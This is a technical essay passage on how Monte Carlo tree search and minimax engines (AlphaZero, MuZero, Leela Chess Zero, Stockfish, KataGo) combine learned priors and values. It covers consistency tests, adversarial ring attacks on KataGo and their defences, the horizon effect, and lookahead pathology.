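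The penalty weight depends on the budget. MuZero's training used 50 simulations per move on Atari video games and 800 in Go. With c = 1, the weights are:

| Moves available | λ at N = 50 | λ at N = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.035 |
| 18, the most in an Atari game | 0.104 | 0.035 |
| 362, on a full Go board | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Grill and colleagues describe the weight as decreasing in N, roughly as 1/√N. The last row doesn't fit that description, because √N/(K + N) rises until N reaches K and then falls. But we can infer little from the formula about a search with far fewer simulations than moves. With 50 simulations and 362 moves, the bound on the gap is 0.88, so almost any visit counts would satisfy it.

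At any finite budget, then, the search maximizes a mixture of estimated value and habit, where habit means what the network would have played without searching. The budget sets the proportions. To see how much this can matter, take two moves, X and Y. The network scores X and everything after it at 0.5, and Y and everything after it at 0.6. The prior gives X 0.9 and Y 0.1. Solving the equations with c = 1 gives:

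| N | Share for X | Share for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 23% |
| 252 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 30% | 70% |

The preferred move changes from X to Y at about 250 simulations, although the value estimates are the same at every budget. An actual search shifts toward Y even more slowly at first, because Y starts with an average value of 0. It first tries Y on simulation 42, and Y has received 9 of the 50 visits when the smaller budget runs out.

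The earlier result, that an evaluator with no Bellman residual gives the same choice at every depth, assumes that the planner uses only the evaluator's values. Here the choice between X and Y reverses even if their scores satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, because the prior ranks the moves differently. If the same move had both the highest value and the highest prior, it would have the largest share at every N. A system of this kind therefore needs values that are consistent with one another and a prior that agrees with them.

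With unlimited simulations, the penalty disappears and only the values matter. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) note in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that an older version of the algorithm provably finds the best move in this limit, but they also construct games in which more search makes it play worse.

### The self-play training loop

AlphaZero's prior isn't an independent opinion about the game. It comes from earlier searches. During training the program plays both sides of a game, running 800 simulations for each move and then picking a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. It also mixes random noise into the prior at the root, so that moves with a low prior sometimes get a chance. At the end, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. For each position in the game, training then adjusts the network to reduce

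$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where v is the network's value, p is its prior, and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a. (There is also a small penalty on large network weights.) The first term trains the value to predict the result, and the second trains the prior to imitate the search. The updated network guides the next games. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games of chess.

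Because the prior is trained to imitate the search, it gradually shifts toward the move with the higher value. In the example of X and Y, if the search uses 50 simulations, the values stay fixed, and the network copies the exact solution perfectly after each round, Y's prior rises from 10% to 23%, then to 41%, then to 59%. After three rounds, a search with 50 simulations prefers Y, which originally required more than 250. In this idealized case, training removes the disagreement between prior and value that caused the reversal.

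Something like this appears to happen in practice. After training, MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which means following the prior alone, and its average score stopped improving at around 100 simulations. The MuZero paper takes this as a sign that the network had learned to provide the benefits of search, although it also suggests that errors in the learned model limited the gains from more search. In Go, adding simulations continued to help well beyond the number used in training.

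The value term also promotes consistency, even without a penalty like PCZero's. Every position in a game has the game's result as its target, apart from the sign for whose turn it is, so training brings the values before and after a move closer together.

Each search evaluates up to 800 new positions, but the game moves on to only one of them, so only about one in 800 evaluated positions gets its own training target. The network's scores for the rest depend on how well it generalizes from positions that occurred in games, yet the search uses those scores to decide which moves to reject.

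Training corrects overrated positions sooner than underrated ones. The search tends to steer towards a position the network overrates, so the program plays into it and loses, and training lowers the score. If the network underrates a position, the search avoids it, so no game result arrives to correct the mistake. The noise at the root helps correct underrating, but only for moves available from positions the games already reach.

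Training teaches the value to predict the result of the program's actual play, which includes random choices, so it doesn't target Bellman consistency in the sense used here, even on positions that self-play visits often. Suppose that from some position the program chooses Y, worth 0.6, 70% of the time and X, worth 0.5, otherwise. The correct prediction is then 0.57, but the Bellman backup is 0.6, which leaves a residual of 0.03 with no prediction error. This part of the residual shrinks as play becomes less random, and in match play the program takes the most visited move.

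### Variants that change the answer

Since visit counts only approximate the solution, Grill and colleagues tried using the exact solution instead. They give several reasons why the counts do badly when there are few simulations. If the search finds a strong continuation late, it may take many more visits for the counts to reflect it. Counts are also whole numbers, so five simulations can produce only a few different policies. And a move with no visits can't improve its standing.

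On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, their version clearly beat a scaled-down MuZero when both trained with 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations, the two performed similarly. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from training the prior on the exact solution, which suggests that the main problem with small searches was the training targets they produced. The change removes the approximation error, but λ still depends on N, so X and Y would still swap places at about 250 simulations.

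Frankston and Howard go further and compute the exact solution at every position in the tree, working from the last positions back to the root. In their example, going left ends the game with a payoff of 1, and going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. The prior gives the two moves equal probability at each choice. With 1,003 simulations, their method gives the move leading to 2 a probability of 99.6% at the second choice, values that position at about 1.98, and goes right at the root with a probability of 98.4%. A method that averaged the second choice's payoffs using the prior would value it at −0.5 and go left. Each step is a softened Bellman backup with a known objective, so it is much easier to say what this search maximizes than what PUCT maximizes.

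However, the search no longer adapts to what it finds, because it allocates simulations according to the prior alone. A move with a prior of 0.1% gets either one simulation or none out of 800, and if it gets none, its share in the final policy is zero. The prior has somewhat less influence on how the search weighs its results, but more on which moves it explores. Frankston and Howard accept this for speed, because the computer can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. They report that searching a single position is often more than 40 times faster, and that networks for Connect Four, Dots and Boxes, and Othello reached the same quality in about a third of the training time.

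Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero address a more basic failure, in which search can make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1, and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses its only two simulations on the two most probable moves never finds the third, so it earns 0.

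Their solution is to draw the candidate moves at random. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior and keeps the moves with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing moves from the prior without repeats. It then evaluates these candidates, adds a multiple of each move's value to its total, and plays the move with the highest sum. Reusing the same random numbers guarantees that the chosen move is at least as good as the one the prior alone would have picked on that draw. In the example, two draws include the third move about 49% of the time, so the expected result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

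With more simulations, the program narrows the candidates in stages. For a budget of 200 and 16 candidates, it spends 50 simulations in each of four stages and drops the worse half after each one. Training then moves the prior towards a policy proportional to

$$P(a)\,\exp\big((50 + n_{\max})\,Q(a)\big)$$

where n_max is the visit count of the most visited move, and moves without visits receive an estimate of the position's overall value in place of Q. This is again a compromise between value and prior that depends on the budget, but value has far more weight from the start. After one visit each to X and Y, this policy already gives Y about 95%. The reversal at 250 simulations all but disappears, since Y comes out ahead as soon as the search has visited it.

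That is an improvement only if Y really is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that few versions of Monte Carlo tree search provably improve on the prior. But the proof by Danihelka and colleagues requires correct move values, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on their method, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. With a learned evaluator, the new policy is better according to the network's own estimates. If the network has overrated Y by 0.2, the same formula shifts the policy to the worse move almost immediately, whereas AlphaZero would have shifted later because it stays closer to the prior.

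Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, try to set this balance separately for each move. They take a move's estimated advantage over the current policy and multiply it by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(a)}$$

where σ²(a) is the estimated variance of the error in that advantage and τ² is a constant for how much true advantages typically vary. If the two are equal, the move keeps half of its estimated advantage. In the search, they assume that the variance of a move's value estimate falls in proportion to its number of visits, so with roughly nine times as many visits it would keep about 90%. Gumbel AlphaZero uses the visits of the most visited move to set the weight for all of them, which gives a barely examined move the same credit as a thoroughly examined one.

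In 9 × 9 Go, the new rule finished training about 108 Elo points ahead of Gumbel AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 65% against it. The lead grew to 277 points when the network also predicted a separate value for each move. When Oren and colleagues compared searches that used a fixed network, their version with these extra predictions was the strongest at every budget they tested, in both Go and chess. The derivation assumes that errors are unbiased and independent across positions and moves. Visit counts reflect how much noise remains in an average but not any error that the whole subtree shares, so the rule would treat the value estimate of a heavily visited and consistently overrated move as almost completely reliable.

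## How consistent chess and Go engines are when tested

Researchers testing real engines have found both independent errors, which search can average out, and shared errors, which it can't. In chess, researchers measured how fast inconsistencies disappear as an engine searches more, mostly on positions from ordinary games. In Go, researchers trained an opponent to reach positions that the network misjudges, and even very large amounts of search often failed to correct the errors.

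### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that works much like AlphaZero. They let it search 400 nodes (positions in the search tree) per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play.

Besides the forced-move, recommended-move and board-symmetry checks described earlier, the researchers ran a mirroring check, which swaps White's and Black's setups. The symmetry check needs boards without pawns, which are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 of them at random and recorded the largest difference in evaluation across seven rotations and reflections. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games.

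The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The recommended-move check is a Bellman test of the whole combined system. Let V_N(s) be Leela's evaluation of position s after searching N nodes, from the viewpoint of the player to move. In chess, the Bellman equation requires V_N(s) to equal the highest value of −V_N(s′) among the positions s′ that the player can move to, with a minus sign because the opponent moves next. If s* is the position after the recommended move, the check measures

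$$\left|V_N(s) + V_N(s^*)\right|$$

This gap equals the Bellman residual as long as the recommended move would still come out best if Leela searched every alternative separately. V_N includes any corrections the search has made to the network's scores, so a large gap is an inconsistency that the search did not correct.

Some of the small gaps come from the search's averaging, not from the network. Leela's evaluation of s averages in poor replies that the search tried for the opponent, while its evaluation of s* counts only the best reply, so the value at s tends to be slightly too favourable to the player. The forced-move check probably fails less often because its two searches cover almost the same tree. When only one move is legal, the search before that move has no alternatives to explore.

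The large gaps are real mistakes. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate. The gap was above 0.5 in about 120 of the 400,000 positions, and in a few it was above 1, half the width of the scale. The worst-case bounds on drift between search depths depend on the largest residual, which is much larger than the typical one, so they are almost useless for Leela.

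### How quickly search removes the failures

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different search budgets. One node means no search at all.

| Nodes | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

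The first 100 nodes removed most of the large failures. Gaps above 0.25 became about 22 times rarer, while the number of gaps above 0.05 fell by less than half. Failures then fell slowly but steadily, becoming 3 to 6.6 times rarer between 400 and 3,200 nodes, depending on the threshold. Each doubling of the search removed about 30% to 50% of those that remained.

If the errors were independent and equal in size, averaging four times as many scores would halve the typical error. If the gaps at 100 nodes also followed a bell curve, halving them would cut the share of positions with gaps above 0.1 from 7.7% to about 0.04% at 400 nodes. The actual share was 2.6%. This comparison is rough because tree search isn't a simple average, but it suggests that some positions are much harder than others, and that the scores the search combines in those positions tend to be wrong in the same direction.

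In a second experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of random sampling to look for pawnless boards that Leela evaluated differently after a 180° rotation. In each generation, the algorithm kept the boards with the largest differences, swapped pieces between them, and made small changes such as moving one piece. This search also found failures. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the first run found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of boards, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. The paper's claim of up to nine times more failures comes from this comparison, but the ratio is imprecise because it is based on roughly 45 boards against 5. The increase was also limited to large failures, since differences above 0.05 were less common than in the random sample (8.9% against 15.0%).

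Two further runs gave similar results, and one found a difference above 1, which random sampling never did. Breeding from bad boards can only help if similar boards also tend to be bad, so Leela's largest errors seem to cluster among similar boards.

### Stockfish and the number of nodes

Stockfish uses a different search algorithm from Leela's and can evaluate positions with either a small, fast neural network called NNUE or a "classical" formula that chess experts wrote by hand. Fluri and colleagues first adjusted the search budgets until each version played as well as Leela did with 400 nodes. The network version needed about 81,000 nodes. The classical version needed about 4.1 million according to the paper's description of its set-up, but a later passage says 1.4 million. They also ran the classical version with only 81,000 nodes. The table shows how often evaluations differed by more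 than 0.25.

| Evaluator and nodes | Recommended move | Mirroring | Forced move | Symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 81,000 | 5.1% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Classical, about 4.1 million | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Classical, 81,000 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 12.4% |

The first two versions are equally strong, but the one with the weaker evaluator and more nodes was more consistent on every check. With equal nodes, its advantage disappeared. Fluri and colleagues treat this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluator. The recommended-move and mirroring results fit that view well, but on the other two checks the network was clearly more consistent than the formula at equal nodes, so the evaluator matters there too.

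These percentages aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win once its estimated chance of winning is high enough, while Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate. This makes Stockfish's differences look larger.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, combines a network with tree search much as AlphaZero does. It measures its search budget in visits, which correspond to simulations.

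Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could only place stones and pass, like any other player. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

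| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the overall decline from 100% is clear.

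The adversary is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it had a beginner's rank. It beats KataGo by creating one unusual shape. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs have trouble judging whether a group that loops around and connects to itself is safe. Such groups are very rare in normal games.

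In one game that an expert analysed, the adversary began surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved it with a simple move at any time before move 189, and would have won by a huge margin. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

### Why search did not find the danger

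The search could have corrected the network by following a line of play as far as the capture. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, and found the last moment in each when KataGo could still have won. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves later. If each player had 200 legal moves at every turn, an exhaustive search eight moves deep would have to examine more than 10¹⁸ lines.

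Tree search avoids this explosion by following the network's priors and values, but here both probably keep it from examining the capture. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it is unlikely to give high priors to the moves that threaten the ring or to the move that saves it. It also scores nearly every position along the way as close to a certain win, so a defensive move looks no better than any other. Until the search gets close to the capture, extra visits only add more wrong scores to the average. Once it does get close, the line that ends in capture still needs enough visits to outweigh all the others.

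More search helps when the trap is shallow. Wang and colleagues chose ten deciding positions from games that KataGo lost to an earlier version of the adversary while searching with 1,600 visits. With 50,000 visits, KataGo selected a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 it did so in eight. This is better evidence than the adversary's falling win rates in full games, because KataGo might also lose less often with more search by forming fewer rings.

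But the adversary adapted as well. In games against KataGo with less search, the capture was only 6.4 moves away on average, so training against stronger searches seems to have taught the adversary to set up captures further in advance. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

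### Defences, and KataGo in 2026

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some self-play games that start from ring positions, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against one newer network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

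In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks. A new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research institute FAR.AI. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

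They also ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary won 42% of games against it even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. More search was an effective defence against a separately trained adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That adversary was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended network.

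KataGo's network was convolutional and built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which could explain why it judged groups locally and failed on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines both designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable. They consider self-play a more likely cause than the convolutional design, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never have to learn to judge rings.

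A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an earlier post about the original attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two fixable bugs or a huge number of misjudgements. The later results fall between the two. Most of the successful attacks use rings, but the rings vary in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, yet networks trained on some variants fail on others.

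One other attack, the "gift" attack, did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits and became less effective with more search. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* speculated that it also works by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to notice.

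Defending against a known attack takes fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Training KataGo against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make it robust, but nobody has shown this yet.

KataGo has since added experimental support for training transformers, according to the notes for its May 2026 release. *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that the new transformer networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. This is a vendor's account of playing strength. Published tests of the ring attack appear to stop at the May 2024 network, so nobody knows how often the attack would beat the transformer networks. The vision transformer result is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

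In July 2026, KataGo also lost a match to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says Shin had a two-stone handicap and describes his play in the deciding game as calm and territorial. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo can reportedly weigh about 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit. Neither account describes anything like a ring attack, so the match is evidence about KataGo's strength under those conditions, not its robustness.

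### Scattered and shared errors

Search deals well with scattered errors, where the network misjudges a position but judges most of the positions after it correctly. Most of Leela's large inconsistencies seem to be of this kind, because the first 100 nodes of search removed nearly all of them. But in the ring positions, the network makes the same mistake throughout a region of the game, so the search checks one wrong score against others that are wrong for the same reason.

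Wang and colleagues found signs of this common cause inside KataGo's network. They compared two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring. The network's activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training on ring positions changed the activity in much the same places.

Different programs share the error too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that it should have had almost no chance of beating. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against a strong KataGo-based program online. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move. Averaging the evaluations of several such programs would therefore be a poor defence.

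Search can correct even an error shared by many related positions if it can reach a position without that error within a few moves. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move in every game, but KataGo won only three. This error was as widespread and confident as the one about rings, yet the attack stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. The search needed to look only two moves ahead to reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the score.

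Consistency checks have the same limitation as search, because they also compare the engine's evaluations with one another. For most of a game that it lost to the ring attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%, so a recommended-move check would have found almost no inconsistency. A large discrepancy appeared only when the capture was imminent, which was usually too late to save the ring.

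## Whether a search agent keeps one preference ordering as its budget grows

The checks on Leela and Stockfish mostly held the search budget fixed and compared related positions. We can also hold the position fixed and vary the budget. Let V_N(a) be the value a planner gives to move a after searching with budget N. The planner ranks a above b at budget N if V_N(a) is higher than V_N(b) or, for a program like AlphaZero, if a has more visits. Whenever the top-ranked move changes between two budgets, there is at least one preference reversal, between the old top move and the new one. Two bad moves can also swap places without changing which move the planner plays.

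If an engine searches every line to a fixed depth, its budget is that depth, which chess programmers count in plies. A ply is one move by one player.

### Three depths, three moves

Suppose an evaluator mostly counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop or knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. White can capture a pawn defended by a black bishop, using the queen, develop a piece for a gain of 0.2, or move a knight to attack both black rooks. Black has no reply that changes the figures below.

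| Depth | Queen takes pawn | Develop a piece | Attack the rooks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.2 | 0 | Queen takes pawn |
| 2 | −8 | +0.2 | 0 | Develop a piece |
| 3 | −7.8 | +1.2 | +5 | Attack the rooks |

At depth 2, the search includes the bishop capturing the queen. At depth 3, it includes the knight capturing whichever rook Black leaves behind. The developing move also gains a point at depth 3, but only because the search now ends on White's move and can stop after the queen takes the pawn, before Black recaptures. Engines reduce this problem with quiescence search, which continues past the depth limit, usually by following captures, until the position settles.

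### The horizon effect

Quiescence search often fails when a loss lies a few quiet moves beyond the search's depth limit. Suppose White has a trapped bishop, and Black needs one preparatory move before taking it, so the capture comes at ply 4. White also has two pawn sacrifices that Black must answer immediately, and each delays the capture by two plies.

A four-ply search scores losing the bishop at −3 and sacrificing a pawn at −1, because the sacrifice delays the bishop's capture to ply 6, beyond the search limit. The program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the capture is again four plies away, so it gives up the other pawn and then loses the bishop anyway, for a total loss of 5 points instead of 3. A six-ply search also starts with a sacrifice, because two sacrifices delay the capture to ply 8. The program keeps its pawns only when the search reaches eight plies.

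The horizon effect occurs when a chess program plays delaying moves that push a loss beyond its search depth. *Variable Depth Search* describes it as a primary concern of early chess programmers, who concluded that a program had to search some lines deeper than others. The delaying moves were often checks, which the opponent can't ignore.

*Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post on chess research by Tamal Biswas and Ken Regan, describes a late reversal. In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight in a line that seemed to leave him a pawn ahead. Stockfish 6 rated the capture as bad at low depths and as good from depth 9 to depth 14. At depth 15 it found the refutation, a knight move by Viswanathan Anand that made a black pawn unstoppable. An engine that stopped between depths 9 and 14 would have seen no sign of the reversal in its recent evaluations.

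### How often engines change their minds

Several researchers have measured how often an engine's best move changes when it searches one ply deeper. Heinz (1999) ran his program DarkThought to 14 plies and compared the results with earlier ones for Crafty. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, the two programs still changed their best move in about 16% of searches on average. Between 30% and 50% of the new choices were moves that the program had not ranked first at any shallower depth.

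In the other changes, the search went back to a move it had chosen earlier. In *Experimental Results*, which covers 343 test positions, Heinz explains that these returns typically happen when several good moves have nearly equal scores. The returns include the well-known alternation between odd and even depths.

Guid and Bratko (2007) used a much larger set of over 40,000 positions. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) gives the detailed results, from world championship games searched to 12 plies. The table shows how often the best move changed from the previous depth. "Balanced" means that the 12-ply evaluation was between 0 and 1 pawn in White's favour, and "winning" means that it was at least 2.

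| Program and positions | Depth 3 | Depth 8 | Depth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, balanced | 36.0% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Crafty, White winning | 37.4% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Rybka, balanced | 28.6% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Rybka, White winning | 22.4% | 15.2% | 12.2% |

Crafty changed its best move about three times per balanced position between depths 2 and 12, based on the sum of the rates at each depth. About 1.3 of those changes went back to a move it had chosen at an earlier depth.

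The rate falls with depth. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to a depth of 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move decreases exponentially, and faster for positions near the end of the game. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported a rate below 2% from 16 plies on for his program Rebel. That figure is much lower than the others, but it comes from a running tally of Rebel's searches, so it isn't directly comparable.

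Among the four programs Guid compared, the stronger a program was, the less often it changed its choice. He suggests that the rate of change may be a sensible way to compare the evaluators of successful programs, but he leaves the question open. It can't work for every program, since one that always chose the alphabetically first move would never change its choice, but he considers that case contrived.

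All of these engines used hand-written evaluation formulas, so the percentages may not carry over to neural evaluators. Leela's inconsistencies also became rarer with more search, but that test compared evaluations before and after a move rather than counting changes of best move.

### What the convergence proof promises

Monte Carlo tree search comes with a guarantee that the reversals eventually end. The guarantee is for UCT, "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", an older version of the algorithm that has no prior policy. At each position it follows the move with the highest

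$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

with the same symbols as in the PUCT rule. As Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize the theory, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT identifies the best action in the limit of unlimited simulations. They also proved that the total cost of trying worse actions grows only logarithmically. The logarithm of the budget merely doubles between 1,000 simulations and 1 million.

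In a finite game, this holds even with a terrible evaluator, because an unlimited search visits the final positions again and again, and the rules determine their values. We can therefore learn very little from the theorem about chess at any budget a computer can reach. The theorem also allows any number of reversals before the search settles.

Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that UCT can need time faster than exponential in the depth of the tree to find the best outcome. Even exponential growth would be impractical, since a tree with two moves at each of 50 levels has about 10¹⁵ final positions. In their example, the best outcome is surrounded by a huge number of worse ones, so early simulations lead the search away from it. The example is artificial, but it rules out a useful limit on search time that holds for all trees.

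### Games in which more search makes play worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan built a family of two-player games to test whether extra search helps on average before the limit. Every position is a win for one of the players. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves them losing. If they are winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability ρ, the critical rate. Every move from a won position therefore keeps the win when ρ = 0, and only one does when ρ = 1. The same ρ applies to both players.

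To imitate a realistic evaluator, they used Stockfish's hand-written formula to score chess positions without lookahead. They grouped the scores by whether each position was won or lost according to a 20-ply search, and drew scores for their artificial positions from the two groups. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games with a maximum depth of 50 and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. They measured how often UCT chose a correct first move, relative to its accuracy with 10 simulations.

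With ρ = 1, more search eventually made the choices worse for every branching factor, evaluator and exploration constant tested. UCT could choose well with a tree of 100 positions but worse with one of 10,000. With ρ = 0.9, this mostly happened when there were more moves per position and the search explored more evenly. With ρ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. Researchers call the effect lookahead pathology.

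Bad evaluations alone do not explain it. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with ρ = 1 and a budget of N, UCT is pathological even with a perfect evaluator if

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\log N}}$$

An exploration constant this large harms the search by spreading its visits evenly over the whole tree. If each position has two moves, one correct and one wrong, a perfect evaluator gives the correct move 1 and the wrong move 0 immediately after the first move. One level down, all the positions after the correct move are still wins, but so are half of those after the wrong move, because the opponent can now make a mistake. The difference in the share of wins halves at every level while the number of positions doubles, so each level gives the correct move exactly one more winning position than the wrong move.

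| Levels searched below each first move | Positions below each move, including the first | Difference between the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 63 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 0.005 |

The search would have chosen correctly with a single simulation for each move, but after ten levels the correct move leads by only 11 wins out of 2,047 positions. If the search is partway through the next level, chance differences in which positions it has visited can easily outweigh that lead.

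A perfect evaluator has no Bellman residual, so by the linking result, a planner that backed up the best value would make the same choice at every depth. The result doesn't apply to UCT because UCT backs up averages. The theorem's constant is unrealistically large, at about 330 for only 100 simulations with values between 0 and 1, but in the experiments the decline often appeared with much smaller constants.

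It is less clear whether chess resembles these games. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled about 20,000 positions for each combination of game stage and style of play, and estimated that 40–50% had a critical rate above 0.9. Their method counts any positive evaluation as a win and any negative one as a loss, so a move that changes the evaluation of a nearly equal position from +0.1 to −0.1 counts as throwing away a win, even though the right result may be a draw either way. This probably inflates the rate. The rate also varies during a real game, and programs like AlphaZero have a prior that stops them from exploring evenly. The experiments show that pathology can occur even when the best outcome isn't deliberately hidden, but not that it affects chess engines.

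### Why minimax usually works anyway

Researchers found the same problem in ordinary minimax search in the 1980s. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, reports that Beal built a simple mathematical model to explain why looking ahead helps, but found that the backed-up values were slightly less reliable than the original ones. Nau got similar results and showed that the problem can disappear if positions that follow from the same position tend to have similar values. Pearl doubted that this similarity was strong enough in chess, where one move can ruin almost any position. He argued that minimax works because games contain many traps that end them early, and positions just before such an ending are easy to evaluate correctly.

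Sadikov and colleagues tested these explanations on the chess endgame of king and rook against king. They took the exact number of moves to checkmate for every position from a database and added random errors, equally likely to be positive or negative. Both proposed remedies are present in this endgame, yet deeper search did not make the evaluations more accurate.

The reason was a bias towards optimism for White. The planner chooses the lowest estimated number of moves to mate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. Most of this bias appeared at the first step of lookahead, but it affected all moves about equally, so it mostly kept their order. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted it, the errors fell sharply with depth. Unless the evaluator was very poor, deeper search also led to quicker checkmates, up to a limit that depended on the evaluator.

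### Changing estimates or changing preferences

Suppose an engine prefers move A at depth 8, move B at depth 9, and A again at depth 10. On one interpretation, its preference for winning never changed, and more computation only changed its estimate of which move was more likely to win. Similarly, a doctor who changes a prescription after a blood test still wants the patient to recover. Deeper search usually plays better, which supports this view. Guid cites an experiment by Ken Thompson in which his program Belle scored 80% in a 20-game match against a copy that searched one ply less.

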